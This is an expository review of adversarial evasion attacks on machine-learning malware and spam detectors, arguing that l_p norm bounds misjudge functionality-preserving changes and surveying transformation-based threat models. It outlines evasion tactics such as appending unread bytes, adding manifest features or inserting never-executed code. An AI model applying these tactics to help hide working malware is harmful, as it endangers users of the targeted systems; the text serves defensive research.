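# Functionality-preserving attacks on malware and spam detectors, and why l_p norm bounds do not fit them

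## What does it mean to evade a malware or spam detector?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as viruses, ransomware and spyware. Spam is unwanted bulk mail, most of it sent to sell something or to defraud. Detectors for both used to depend on hand-written rules and on signatures, which are patterns that match a known family of bad files. Many now also use machine learning. A model learns from a large set of labelled examples to separate malicious items from harmless ones, and then classifies new, unlabelled items.

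Malware and spam writers can try to evade a detector by altering what they send. The altered program must still run and do its damage, and the altered message must still convey its pitch. An alteration that meets this condition is a functionality-preserving attack, and it can be any size. Research on image classifiers developed around a different requirement, that the change be small as measured by a distance called an l_p norm. Some malware research adopted this requirement along with the attack methods. How well the requirement suits malware and spam depends on what the detector computes from a file or message.

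### From a file to a score

A classifier takes numbers as input, so a detector has to convert each object into a list of numbers. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects (executable files, apps, messages) the problem space, and the set of numerical vectors the feature space. The feature mapping $\varphi$ converts an object $z$ into its vector $x = \varphi(z)$. The classifier computes a score for each class from $x$ and outputs the class with the highest score. With two classes, malicious and benign, this is equivalent to comparing one score with a threshold.

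A simple feature mapping for Android apps is a fixed checklist of properties, such as "asks for permission to send text messages" or "calls the function that reads the phone's identity number". Each app becomes a vector with a 1 for every property it has and a 0 for every property it lacks. A linear classifier has one learned weight per property and adds up the weights of those present. If the weights are 1.2, 0.9 and −0.8 and the threshold is 1.5, an app with the vector (1, 1, 0) scores 2.1 and the detector flags it. Adding the third property lowers the score to 1.3, below the threshold. DREBIN, the Android detector that Pierazzi and colleagues attack, works this way, with a far longer checklist.

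Other detectors use a file's raw bytes instead of the checklist. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) built one such detector, a neural network for Windows programs called MalConv, in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), MalConv accepts up to 2 MB, so it pads shorter files with a special symbol and cuts longer ones off at the limit. It uses a learned table to replace each byte, a value from 0 to 255, with a vector of eight numbers. Then it passes 128 filters over the file in windows of 500 bytes and keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever in the file it occurred. Raff and colleagues chose this design because the parts of a Windows program can be arranged in almost any order without changing what the program does. The last layers turn the responses into a probability, and MalConv classifies the file as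 malware if that probability is 0.5 or higher, according to *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018).

The learned table keeps the network from treating 116 as closer to 117 than to 200, as it would if it computed on the byte values themselves. Raff and colleagues reject that assumption because the meaning of a byte depends on its context. In Intel machine code, for example, 116 can begin the instruction "jump if equal" and 117 the instruction "jump if not equal". *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) likewise describes bytes as categories with no defined distance between them. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces how byte-level detectors have since moved from convolutional networks like MalConv towards transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

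Features that experts design by hand fall between the checklist and the raw bytes. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used set for Windows programs. It represents each program as 2,568 numbers, including file size, header fields, counts of informative strings, a histogram of byte values and details of the digital signature.

The classic features for messages are words. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, used two versions, one that records only whether each vocabulary word is present and one that takes account of how often it occurs. With the three-word vocabulary (cheap, watch, meeting), the message "cheap watch, very cheap" has the counts (2, 1, 0). Their naive Bayes filter learns the ratio of each word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, and scores a message by adding up the logarithms of these ratios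 over its words. The score does not depend on word order.

All of these mappings can work by static analysis, which uses only what can be read from the file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a closed, instrumented environment, often a simulated computer, and records what it does, such as which system functions it calls and which network addresses it contacts. Raff and colleagues expect dynamic analysis to be part of any long-term solution. They avoided it in their own work because it takes much more computing, some malware can detect the test environment and do nothing harmful inside it, and the environment may differ from the victim's machine. Which changes are worth making for an attacker depends on the type of analysis the detector uses. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives the example of inserting code that never executes, which can change the features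 of a static detector but not those of a dynamic one.

### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

An evasion attack changes an input after training has finished, so that the detector misclassifies it. Poisoning tampers with the training data instead. A detector can also miss a malicious file that nobody altered to evade it. The dataset of Joyce and colleagues includes 6,315 malicious files that none of roughly 70 antivirus products flagged at first but several flagged a month or more later. We cannot tell from this count alone whether anyone had altered those files to fool a learned model.

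Biggio and Roli sort attackers by four things they may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. This is rarely realistic, but it gives the defender a worst case to test against. Knowing the parameters lets the attacker compute the gradient of the score, which shows whether raising each feature makes the file look more or less malicious, and how strongly.

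A black-box attacker sees only the detector's outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more narrowly, for attackers who see only the final label, and uses "gray-box" when they also see the confidence score. The wider sense, which covers both, is more convenient as long as one specifies which output the attacker sees. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker has some knowledge of the target. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it classifies malware, and must know roughly what kind of features it uses to choose a change that affects them.

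Without the gradient, the attacker must query the detector by submitting files or messages. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make before the cost gets too high or somebody notices. This budget can run out quickly. A standard way to estimate a gradient from scores, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe, raises one feature slightly, then lowers it slightly, and compares the two scores. A single estimate for a vector of 2,568 numbers takes 5,136 queries. The method also assumes that the attacker can change each feature separately, which a working program rarely permits. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that an attacker who sees only labels, and who can submit any feature vector, can come close to the best evasion of a linear classifier with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

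The attacker can also practise on a surrogate model that stands in for the target. To build it, the attacker collects data similar to the target's, perhaps labels it by querying the real detector, and trains the surrogate on it. The attacker then attacks the surrogate with full knowledge of it and sends the results to the target. This works to the extent that attacks transfer from one model to another. Biggio and Roli report that attacks transferred with high probability in their early experiments, at least when the surrogate and target used the same algorithm on different data.

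Papers then report an attack success rate, which can vary for the same experiment depending on which samples are counted. Work with norms often fixes the l_p distance and reports the fraction of altered examples that the network misclassifies, as *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) does. For malware, the useful figure is the share of originally detected samples that evade detection after alteration. Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 malicious programs, the attacker alters those 900, and 450 of them now pass. The rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%. Also counting the 100 programs that the detector missed from the start gives 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. If 90 of the 450 no longer run, the rate is 40% when they count as failures and about 44% when they are excluded.

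### Norms, and the standard attack on images

A norm assigns a size to a vector, and the size of a change is the norm of the difference between the new vector and the old one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a vector $v$ with $n$ entries:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Suppose a spammer rewrites a message so that its counts of three words go from (1, 4, 2) to (4, 0, 2). The difference is (3, −4, 0), because the first word appears three more times, the second appears four fewer times, and the third appears as often as before.

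| Norm | What it measures | Value for (3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | number of entries that changed | 2 |
| l_1 | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 |
| l_2 | ordinary straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| l_∞ | largest single change | 4 |

Setting $p$ to 1 or 2 in the formula gives l_1 and l_2, and l_∞ is its limit as $p$ goes to infinity. The l_0 count is called a norm but is not strictly one, because doubling a vector leaves the count unchanged. An l_p norm bound limits the size of the change to $\varepsilon$, so the allowed vectors form the l_p ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original.

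For images, the entries are pixel values, and the norm is a proxy for what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner call the l_p norms reasonable approximations of perceptual distance, though they say none is perfect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a more specific argument for l_∞. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to a change of less than that in every pixel.

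The standard image attack looks for the most damaging change inside the ball:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\delta$ the change. The loss $L$ is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Goodfellow and colleagues approximate the maximum in one step by computing the gradient of the loss and moving every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

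The effect of such a small change is easiest to see in a linear model. If the model has $n$ features and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 1,000 features, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the score shifts by 1, although no feature moves by more than 0.01. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.25, and one of their neural networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

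Stronger attacks take many small steps and, whenever one leads out of the ball, move back to the nearest point inside it. This is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the core of a defence. Adversarial training means training a model on altered examples so that it classifies them correctly, and they write it as a min-max problem. For $N$ training examples $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it becomes

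$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds, for each training example, the allowed change $\delta_i$ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to keep this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, training alternates between the two steps. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their network for MNIST stayed above 89% accuracy, while their network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46%. If the loss were small for every change in $S$, no allowed attack could succeed. But projected gradient descent may miss the maximum, so a good result is strong evidence of robustness but not proof.

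The set $S$ contains the allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues used an l_∞ ball because they were working with images, and they describe $S$ as a formal statement of what the attacker can do. The min-max formula does not require $S$ to be a ball.

### Spam filters came before images

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filtering, nine years before the image attacks. Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which both sides know everything about each other, and they limited the spammer by making each change to a message reduce the payoff. In one version, each added word subtracts one unit and a message that gets through earns 20, so the spammer can add up to 20 words. In another, the spammer may only swap words for synonyms. A year later, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of full knowledge and let the spammer learn about the filter by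 querying it.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image, in l_2 norm, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to understand what deep networks learn and had no particular attacker in mind. Biggio and Roli consider the resulting emphasis on minimal changes a misconception in security, since an attacker who can make larger changes will prefer a confident misclassification to a narrow one.

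Attack methods then returned to security research from other domains. Rosenberg and colleagues list a series of them, several built around a particular norm. Spam and malware research had already used distances. Lowd and Meek's cost is a weighted sum of absolute feature changes, which amounts to a weighted l_1 distance, and Biggio and colleagues capped the total change to the feature vector in their 2013 attacks. But Lowd and Meek's weights represented the sales a spammer would lose from each change, so deleting the product's name could cost more than deleting most other words. The adopted attacks introduced a ball whose radius represents how much change a human viewer would fail to notice.

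## Why does an l_p bound misjudge changes to programs and messages?

In an attack on an image classifier, an l_p bound keeps the change unnoticed and also keeps the correct label fixed. A picture that differs only slightly from a picture of a cat still shows a cat, so any other label from the classifier is an error. Pierazzi and colleagues list the limit $\|\delta\|_p \le \delta_{max}$ twice among the constraints behind Carlini and Wagner's image attack, once to preserve what the image shows and once to keep the change imperceptible.

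Testing is easier when every point in an l_p ball is assumed to have the same label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe the ball as a way to propagate labels. A researcher with one labelled image can give the same label to every point near it without having anyone inspect those points. They add that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant small l_p changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems.

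Even for images, l_p distance matches human perception only loosely. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide with pixel values 0 and 1, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes by 1. That is the largest distance possible in any l_p norm, but a viewer still sees the same stripes. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations and translations, and notes that a change with a small norm can also alter what people see. Closeness in an l_p norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) says. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm, for any $p$ from 0 to infinity, matched human perception. Of the 32 papers it surveys, 27 used pixel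 norms in their attacks, half of them because other papers had.

An altered malware program does not have to resemble the original, so a better measure of visual similarity would not fix the bound for malware, though it might for images. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes preserving function as a hard constraint on the attacker and limiting the total amount of change as only a soft one. According to *MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020), ordinary users are unlikely to notice any difference as long as the malware behaves as before.

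### Small changes that break a program, large changes that do no harm

Changing one byte from 116 to 117 can reverse the condition on a jump, so that the program takes the wrong branch. The distance is 1 in every l_p norm, the smallest possible for a change to a file's bytes. Other single-byte changes produce an invalid instruction and crash the program. Images don't break this way, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, because an attacker can give any pixel any valid colour and still have a valid picture. Small changes can also ruin a message. If a spammer deletes the only web address in an advertisement, the text is almost identical but the reader has no way to buy.

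Large changes can leave the function of a program or message intact. An attacker can append 50,000 bytes that a program never uses, which changes 50,000 positions in the detector's input without affecting the program's behaviour. A spammer can rephrase every sentence of a pitch and still sell the same thing. Gilmer and colleagues note that sophisticated malware authors already write polymorphic viruses, which encrypt the harmful part and randomise the routine that decrypts it. Two copies that do the same damage may therefore have few bytes in common.

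A small linear detector shows how this affects a robustness test. Suppose it scores apps on yes/no features and flags every score above 0. One malicious app scores 3.0, which is the sum of the weights of two features the malware needs (+2.0 and +1.5) and a constant of −0.5. The app lacks several harmless features that each have a weight of −0.4.

| Change to the app | New score | l_0 | l_2 | l_∞ | Evades? | Malware still works? |
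|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both needed features | −0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | yes | no |
| Add seven harmless features | 0.2 | 7 | 2.65 | 1 | no | yes |
| Add eight harmless features | −0.2 | 8 | 2.83 | 1 | yes | yes |

An attacker would choose the eight additions because they leave the malware working, but a search for the smallest change would return the two removals, which break it. The detector may even be right to call the stripped app benign, in which case the attack has not caused an error.

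No radius fixes this. With an l_0 limit of 1, the test finds no evasion and the detector looks robust. With any limit from 2 to 7, the test finds evasions, but each one removes at least one feature that the app needs. The ball first includes a working evasion at a limit of 8, where it also includes a great many broken apps. The l_∞ norm doesn't help, because changing a yes/no feature always changes its value by 1, so a radius below 1 forbids every change and a radius of 1 permits every combination of features.

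The same mismatch can make a defence look better than it is. If the defender retrains the detector so that each harmless feature carries only −0.2 while the app's score stays at 3.0, the attacker needs 15 additions instead of eight. That nearly doubles the distance but may add hardly any work. Pierazzi and colleagues found this with Sec-SVM, a hardened version of the Android detector DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly to force an attacker to change more features. Their attack copies working pieces of code from benign apps, and each piece can carry several features. Evading Sec-SVM took more features than evading DREBIN, but general statistics of the finished apps differed little between the two. They conclude that measuring the attacker's effort in l_p distance overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

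### Features that an attacker can add but not remove

In the example, the attacker could add features freely but could not remove the two that mattered. A norm cannot represent this difference because $\|-v\| = \|v\|$ by definition, so adding a feature and removing it are always the same distance. Weighting the features differently does not help, because each weight scales additions and removals of its feature equally.

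Separate limits for each feature can express the rule that features may be added but not removed. Pierazzi and colleagues write these limits as $\delta_{lb} \le \delta \le \delta_{ub}$, where each entry of the change $\delta$ has its own lower and upper limit. For an add-only checklist, the limits are 0 and 1 for a feature the app lacks, and 0 and 0 for a feature it has.

Restricting attackers to adding features is itself a simplification. *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites a series of studies that allow only insertions, and points out that attackers can also delete and replace features. Some parts of a program can be removed without breaking it. Song and colleagues, for instance, list removing debugging information among the changes that leave a Windows program working. Whether a removal is safe depends on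 what the feature does in that particular program, which can't be determined from its position in the feature vector.

### Features with different units, and features that change together

Pixels all have the same unit and range, and each is equally easy to change. The features of a Windows program may include its size in bytes alongside a yes/no entry for a digital signature. If the file grows from 50,000 to 60,000 bytes, the first feature changes by 10,000, and if the file gains a signature, the second changes by 1. Without rescaling, the norm treats the growth as ten thousand times the larger change, although anyone can make a file longer and a valid signature is much harder to get. Rescaling the features to a common range corrects for their different units but not for how hard each one is to change. Rosenberg and colleagues report that, in their own work, appending readable text to the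 end of a malicious file was much easier than adding calls to system functions, which needed a dedicated framework.

For some features, it is unclear what counts as a small change. Rosenberg and colleagues take a program that calls WriteFile, the Windows function that writes to a file, and ask whether replacing it with ReadFile or RegSetValueEx would be the smaller change. ReadFile performs a different operation on the same object, while RegSetValueEx performs a similar operation on a different object, the Windows registry. If the detector has one yes/no feature per function, either replacement switches one feature off and another on, so both have an l_1 distance of 2. Any other swap of two functions would have the same distance, whatever it did to the program.

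Features can also depend on one another. Li and colleagues worked on a malware classification challenge whose features record single Windows calls, pairs of consecutive calls and runs of three. Suppose a program makes the calls A, B, C, D in that order, and the attacker inserts a harmless call X between B and C. If none of these sequences occurs elsewhere in the program, nine features change:

- The call X appears.
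- The pair BC disappears, and the pairs BX and XC appear.
- The runs ABC and BCD disappear, and the runs ABX, BXC and XCD appear.

The attacker only added something to the program, but three features disappeared from the vector. An l_0 limit of 5 excludes this change. The same limit allows a vector that loses the pair BC but keeps the run ABC. No program can produce that vector, because any program that calls A, B, C in a row also calls B, C in a row.

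*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) tries to preserve behaviour without relying on distance. For each class of network traffic or malware, it records the values each feature takes in real data, as a list for categorical features and a minimum and maximum for numeric ones, and keeps every altered example within those limits. Differences in units don't matter because each feature has its own limits. But limits on single features can't capture the dependence between BC and ABC, because two values can each be within their limits even when their combination is impossible.

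### Vectors that no real object has

Many feature vectors do not correspond to any possible program, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that an attack that follows the gradient will tend to produce one of these. For example, the standard image attack changes every feature by a small amount, but an app cannot request one hundredth of a permission. Rounding each entry to the nearest whole number restores the original vector and so undoes the attack.

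Even when the chosen vector contains only whole numbers, the attacker must still find a real, working program or message that has that vector. This is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Against All Odds* (2020), an account of a malware evasion competition, attributes it to the lack of a one-to-one correspondence between problem space and feature space. The problem is much less of an obstacle with images, because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

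*MalProtect* (2023) measured how well image-style attacks evade a malware detector after their invalid changes are undone. It ran three query attacks designed for other domains (Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO) against an adversarially trained detector, then rounded the features to permitted values and reversed every change that the malware could not make. None of the three attacks then achieved any evasion, because the reversed changes had moved the samples across the decision boundary. A query attack designed around the permitted changes evaded the same detector more than 80% of the time. A defender who had tested only with the three image attacks would have thought the detector safe. The experiment checked validity on feature vectors, so it does not establish that the evasive samples would have run.

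### One inserted byte

Detectors that read raw bytes avoid some of these difficulties, since any sequence of bytes is at least a file. They face a different one because an l_p distance compares two vectors position by position.

Take a file that consists of the bytes 10, 200, 30, 90, and insert a 5 at the front. With padding to bring the shorter version to the same length, the comparison looks like this:

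| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 200 | 30 | 90 | padding |
| After | 5 | 10 | 200 | 30 | 90 |

Inserting one byte at the start of a million-byte file shifts every later byte, so it can change as many as 1,000,001 positions. The count is lower if some adjacent bytes are equal. The edit distance between the two files, which is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, is only 1. *RS-Del* (2023) identifies this kind of limitation in l_p bounds for sequence classifiers and proposes using edit distance instead.

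Padding is needed because an l_p distance is defined only for vectors of equal length, and programs range from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes. Records from dynamic analysis vary as much. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reports on program behaviour that ranged from ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to hundreds of thousands.

Edit distance gives a sensible size to an insertion, but it doesn't measure the insertion's effect. Adding a space to the front of an email and adding a byte to the front of a Windows program both have an edit distance of 1. The space changes nothing for the reader, but the byte will normally stop the program from starting, because Windows looks for a fixed signature in the first two bytes.

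### From a size limit to a list of permitted changes

Malware researchers moved away from the image rules in stages. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted an image attack to neural networks they had trained on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, each described by 545,333 yes/no features. They dropped the l_∞ norm as inappropriate because every change to a yes/no feature is exactly 1, and limited the l_1 norm to 20, which allows at most 20 changes.

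They also added a restriction unrelated to size. The attack could only add features, and only those that come from an extra line in the app's manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its components and requests permissions. Adding such a line does not interfere with the app's code. The attack computes the gradient, finds the absent manifest feature that would most raise the probability of "benign", adds it, and repeats until the detector classifies the app as benign or the attack reaches the limit.

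Across networks of different shapes and training mixes, the attack succeeded on about 35% to 84% of the malware that the network had detected before the alteration. It added between 10 and 18 features on average. When Grosse and colleagues trained a network on manifest features alone, the success rate rose to as much as 99%, against about 62% for a comparable network with all the features. The attack was the same in both cases, but the attacker could change a larger share of the manifest-only detector's evidence, and the radius of an l_p ball does not measure that share.

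The limit of 20 is harder to justify than the restriction to additions. Grosse and colleagues chose it so that an altered app would still have an ordinary number of features. Malicious apps in the collection have 62 features on average, and three quarters of them have no more than 83, so an average one stays within that range after 20 additions. But three quarters of all apps, most of which are benign, have no more than 61 features, so an average malicious app exceeds that figure before it is altered. An app that the detector still flags after 20 additions counts as a failed attack, although adding a 21st line to the manifest would take the attacker almost no effort. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise the limit as unrealistic. They also object to the additions themselves, because a defender can find and delete permissions that the code never uses.

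Two years later, Li and colleagues formulated the attack in a similar mixed way, with a lower and upper limit for each feature and an optional norm bound $\varepsilon$ on the whole change.

Song and colleagues dropped the bound in MAB-Malware. The attacker has a list of permitted transformations, each of which should leave the program working, and searches for a sequence of them that makes the detector classify the program as benign. The formal condition requires zero difference in function between the original and altered programs, but does not limit how much the files differ.

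The system considers the size of its changes only after the attack has succeeded. It then tries removing each transformation in turn, leaves out any that the evasion does not need, and tries to replace the rest with smaller versions. Song and colleagues give three reasons for this step: it identifies content worth reusing on other files, shows which change in the features caused the evasion, and lowers the risk of breaking the program.

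*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) still bounds the total distortion, but it also keeps each feature within its valid range and uses an approximate inverse mapping to turn altered vectors back into apps.

### What a realistic attacker can do

Gilmer and colleagues make the general argument against the norm ball as a model of security. They ask what the attacker is free to submit, and distinguish five cases:

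- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives a sample and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives a sample and may change it visibly, as long as it keeps its content.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks like a real input.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content or payload.
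- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything at all.

Malware and spam belong to the fourth case, because the program has to do its damage and the message has to deliver its advertisement. The l_p ball comes closest to the first case. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defence papers that had used the ball, but they could not find a real product or system for which indistinguishability was a firm requirement. In the examples they considered, an attacker might benefit from a subtle change but could use an obvious one if necessary. They find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to a small l_0 change in the defender's features, and they cite Grosse and colleagues' paper as one of two defence papers that assume this.

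An l_p bound also assumes that the attacker starts from a given sample and has to stay close to it. Spammers who put their text into images to get past text filters compose those images from scratch, and a malware author can likewise write a new program. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need to alter anything, because a detector with a non-zero error rate already misses some samples, and the attacker can simply send one of those. A defence that makes a detector more robust inside the l_p ball but increases its ordinary errors makes this attack easier.

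A network that is robust inside a ball may have little robustness outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l_∞ changes of up to 0.3. They altered only background pixels more than two pixels away from any bright part of the digit, so a person could still read it easily, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed six attempts to cause an error. A larger radius would not have solved the problem, because a ball large enough to contain the altered images would also contain other digits. The same problem affects the linear detector, since a radius large enough to include the eight additions also includes the two removals.

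Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in part. He argues that the frequency of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can easily find them, repeat them, and transfer them to other models, and that small-norm attacks exploit such errors. He also defends research on small changes as basic research into how deep networks behave. Neither argument depends on malware authors keeping their changes small.

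### What size can still stand for

Changes do have drawbacks for an attacker, and a limit on their size can represent these when there is a reason for the figure. Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam from their criticism because it gave a realistic justification for its l_0 limit. Size also matters in an attack by Demetrio and colleagues, which Song and colleagues describe. It adds content from benign programs to malware and minimises the sum of the detector's confidence and the size of the added content. The attacker accepts a larger file if it lowers the detector's confidence enough.

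An attacker may also limit some changes to avoid suspicion. Pierazzi and colleagues set no general bound on their Android attack, but early trials produced apps that requested too many permissions, so they allowed each borrowed piece of code to add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous. They saw no need to limit the other statistics, which stayed reasonably close to those of benign apps. Their limit applies to one quantity that an analyst might check and lets the rest of the vector change freely.

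Norms also have a practical advantage, because a distance takes almost no time to compute. Confirming that malware still works may require running it in an isolated environment, which *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) calls inefficient and unrealistic for every altered file. The same survey finds that most attacks still fail to preserve function. A distance cannot replace the missing check, because it does not show whether a file still works.

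The mathematics is convenient too. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who builds a change on a surrogate and keeps its norm within $\varepsilon$. They show that the loss of the target model $F$ can then change by no more than

$$|\Delta L| \le \varepsilon \sup_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left\|\nabla L(F(x+\delta), y)\right\|_*$$

where the starred norm is the dual norm, the matching measure for gradients. If the attacker has an l_1 limit, the dual norm is simply the largest entry of the gradient, ignoring its sign.

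The same reasoning applies to the linear detector's score, whose gradient is its weights. It gives a bound of 5 × 2.0 = 10 for five changes, far more than the 3.0 that the attacker has to remove. But the weight of 2.0 belongs to a feature that the malware needs in order to work. If the attacker can only add harmless features, the largest usable weight is 0.4, so five additions lower the score by at most 2.0 and the detector still flags the app. The count of changes becomes informative once the forbidden ones are excluded. Working malware then needs at least eight additions to pass, and how much protection that gives depends on how hard each addition is to make.

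## How is the set of permitted changes defined instead?

Malware and spam researchers can define the permitted changes as actions an attacker can take on a file or message, rather than as a region around its feature vector. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) restricts the attacker to a set of transformations but does not limit how much the program changes. Pierazzi and colleagues gave a general definition of this kind, which later work on malware often borrows.

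### Transformations and what they can reach

A transformation $T$ takes a real object $z$ and returns another object, $z' = T(z)$. It can add something, remove something, or modify something, which Pierazzi and colleagues treat as a removal combined with an addition. They write a sequence of transformations as

$$\mathbf{T} = T_n \circ T_{n-1} \circ \cdots \circ T_1$$

where $T_1$ comes first. The order can matter. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, alter the function calls of Android apps in two ways, and always in the same order, because the reverse order could crash the app.

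The semantic perturbation space of $z$ contains every object the attacker can reach from $z$ through a sequence of permitted transformations. Gimenez and colleagues write $P \preceq_M P'$ when the transformations in a set $M$ can turn program $P$ into program $P'$. Every program is reachable from itself, and if $P'$ is reachable from $P$ and $P''$ from $P'$, then $P''$ is reachable from $P$. But the relation may hold in only one direction. If the attacker can add sections to a program but not remove them, the longer program is reachable from the shorter one but not the reverse. An l_p ball cannot express this because l_p distance is the same in both directions.

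### The four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues ask attack designers to state four things in advance: which transformations are available, what the object must still do, how it must look to a person, and which automatic clean-up steps it must survive.

The available transformations form a set $\mathcal{T}$. For an image, the attacker may set any pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255. For a program, $\mathcal{T}$ might contain only the insertion of function calls that have no effect. The contents of $\mathcal{T}$ depend on the file format and the attacker's access. Gimenez and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically, but removing the functions it imports requires the source code. Someone who rents malware from its developer may not have the source code.

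Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did. For programs, no general procedure can check this. Pierazzi and colleagues cite this result without proving it, but it follows from the halting problem. Given a malware program $M$ and any other program $P$, one can build a program $Q$ that first runs $P$ in isolation, discards its output, and then does exactly what $M$ does. $Q$ does the same damage as $M$, only later, if $P$ eventually stops, and no damage if $P$ runs forever. A procedure that could always tell whether $Q$ and $M$ are equivalent could therefore also tell whether $P$ stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program. Particular cases can still be easy to check. For example, an analyst who knows that nothing ever reads the last 100 bytes of a file can be sure that changing them won't affect what the program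 does.

Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define equivalence relative to a suite $\Upsilon$ of automated tests. If $[\![z]\!]^{\tau}$ is the behaviour that $z$ shows in test $\tau$, the requirement is

$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![\mathbf{T}(z)]\!]^{\tau} \quad \text{for every } \tau \in \Upsilon$$

A test might give both programs the same input and compare their outputs, or compare the lists of system functions that they call.

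When a test suite defines the permitted changes, the definition is only as strict as the tests. Scano and colleagues repaired the code for Pierazzi and colleagues' Android attack and put the altered apps through increasingly strict tests. All 100 apps passed a smoke test, which checks that an app can be repackaged and installed. They then ran 50 of the apps, and none had a fatal error. But when they compared the recorded function calls with those of the original apps, only 32 of the 50 passed according to their table of results, or 38 according to their text. Tests can also reject an app that works. Two apps altered by Scano and colleagues' own attack failed because the recording tool could not reconstruct the full list of calls.

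The alternative is to preserve function by construction, using only transformations that cannot change what the program does. An attacker can append bytes that the program never reads, or put new code behind a condition that is never true. Testing is then unnecessary if the reasoning is right and the software that makes the change has no faults. Pierazzi and colleagues used conditions that are never true, and Scano and colleagues attribute the differences in function calls to those conditions, which run even though the code behind them does not. The reasoning can therefore be wrong in a way that only a test reveals.

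The attacks on text that Pierazzi and colleagues review replace characters with similar-looking ones or words with related words. Human readers have to judge whether a changed message keeps its meaning, because there is no equivalent of running a program to check that it still works.

Plausibility requires the altered object to look genuine to a person who inspects it. Pierazzi and colleagues represent this requirement as a set $\Pi$ of pass-or-fail tests, most of them manual. For example, researchers who disguised the authorship of source code surveyed developers on whether the result looked as if a person had written it. Plausibility matters more for spam, because the recipient reads the whole message, than for malware, where it matters only if an analyst examines the file.

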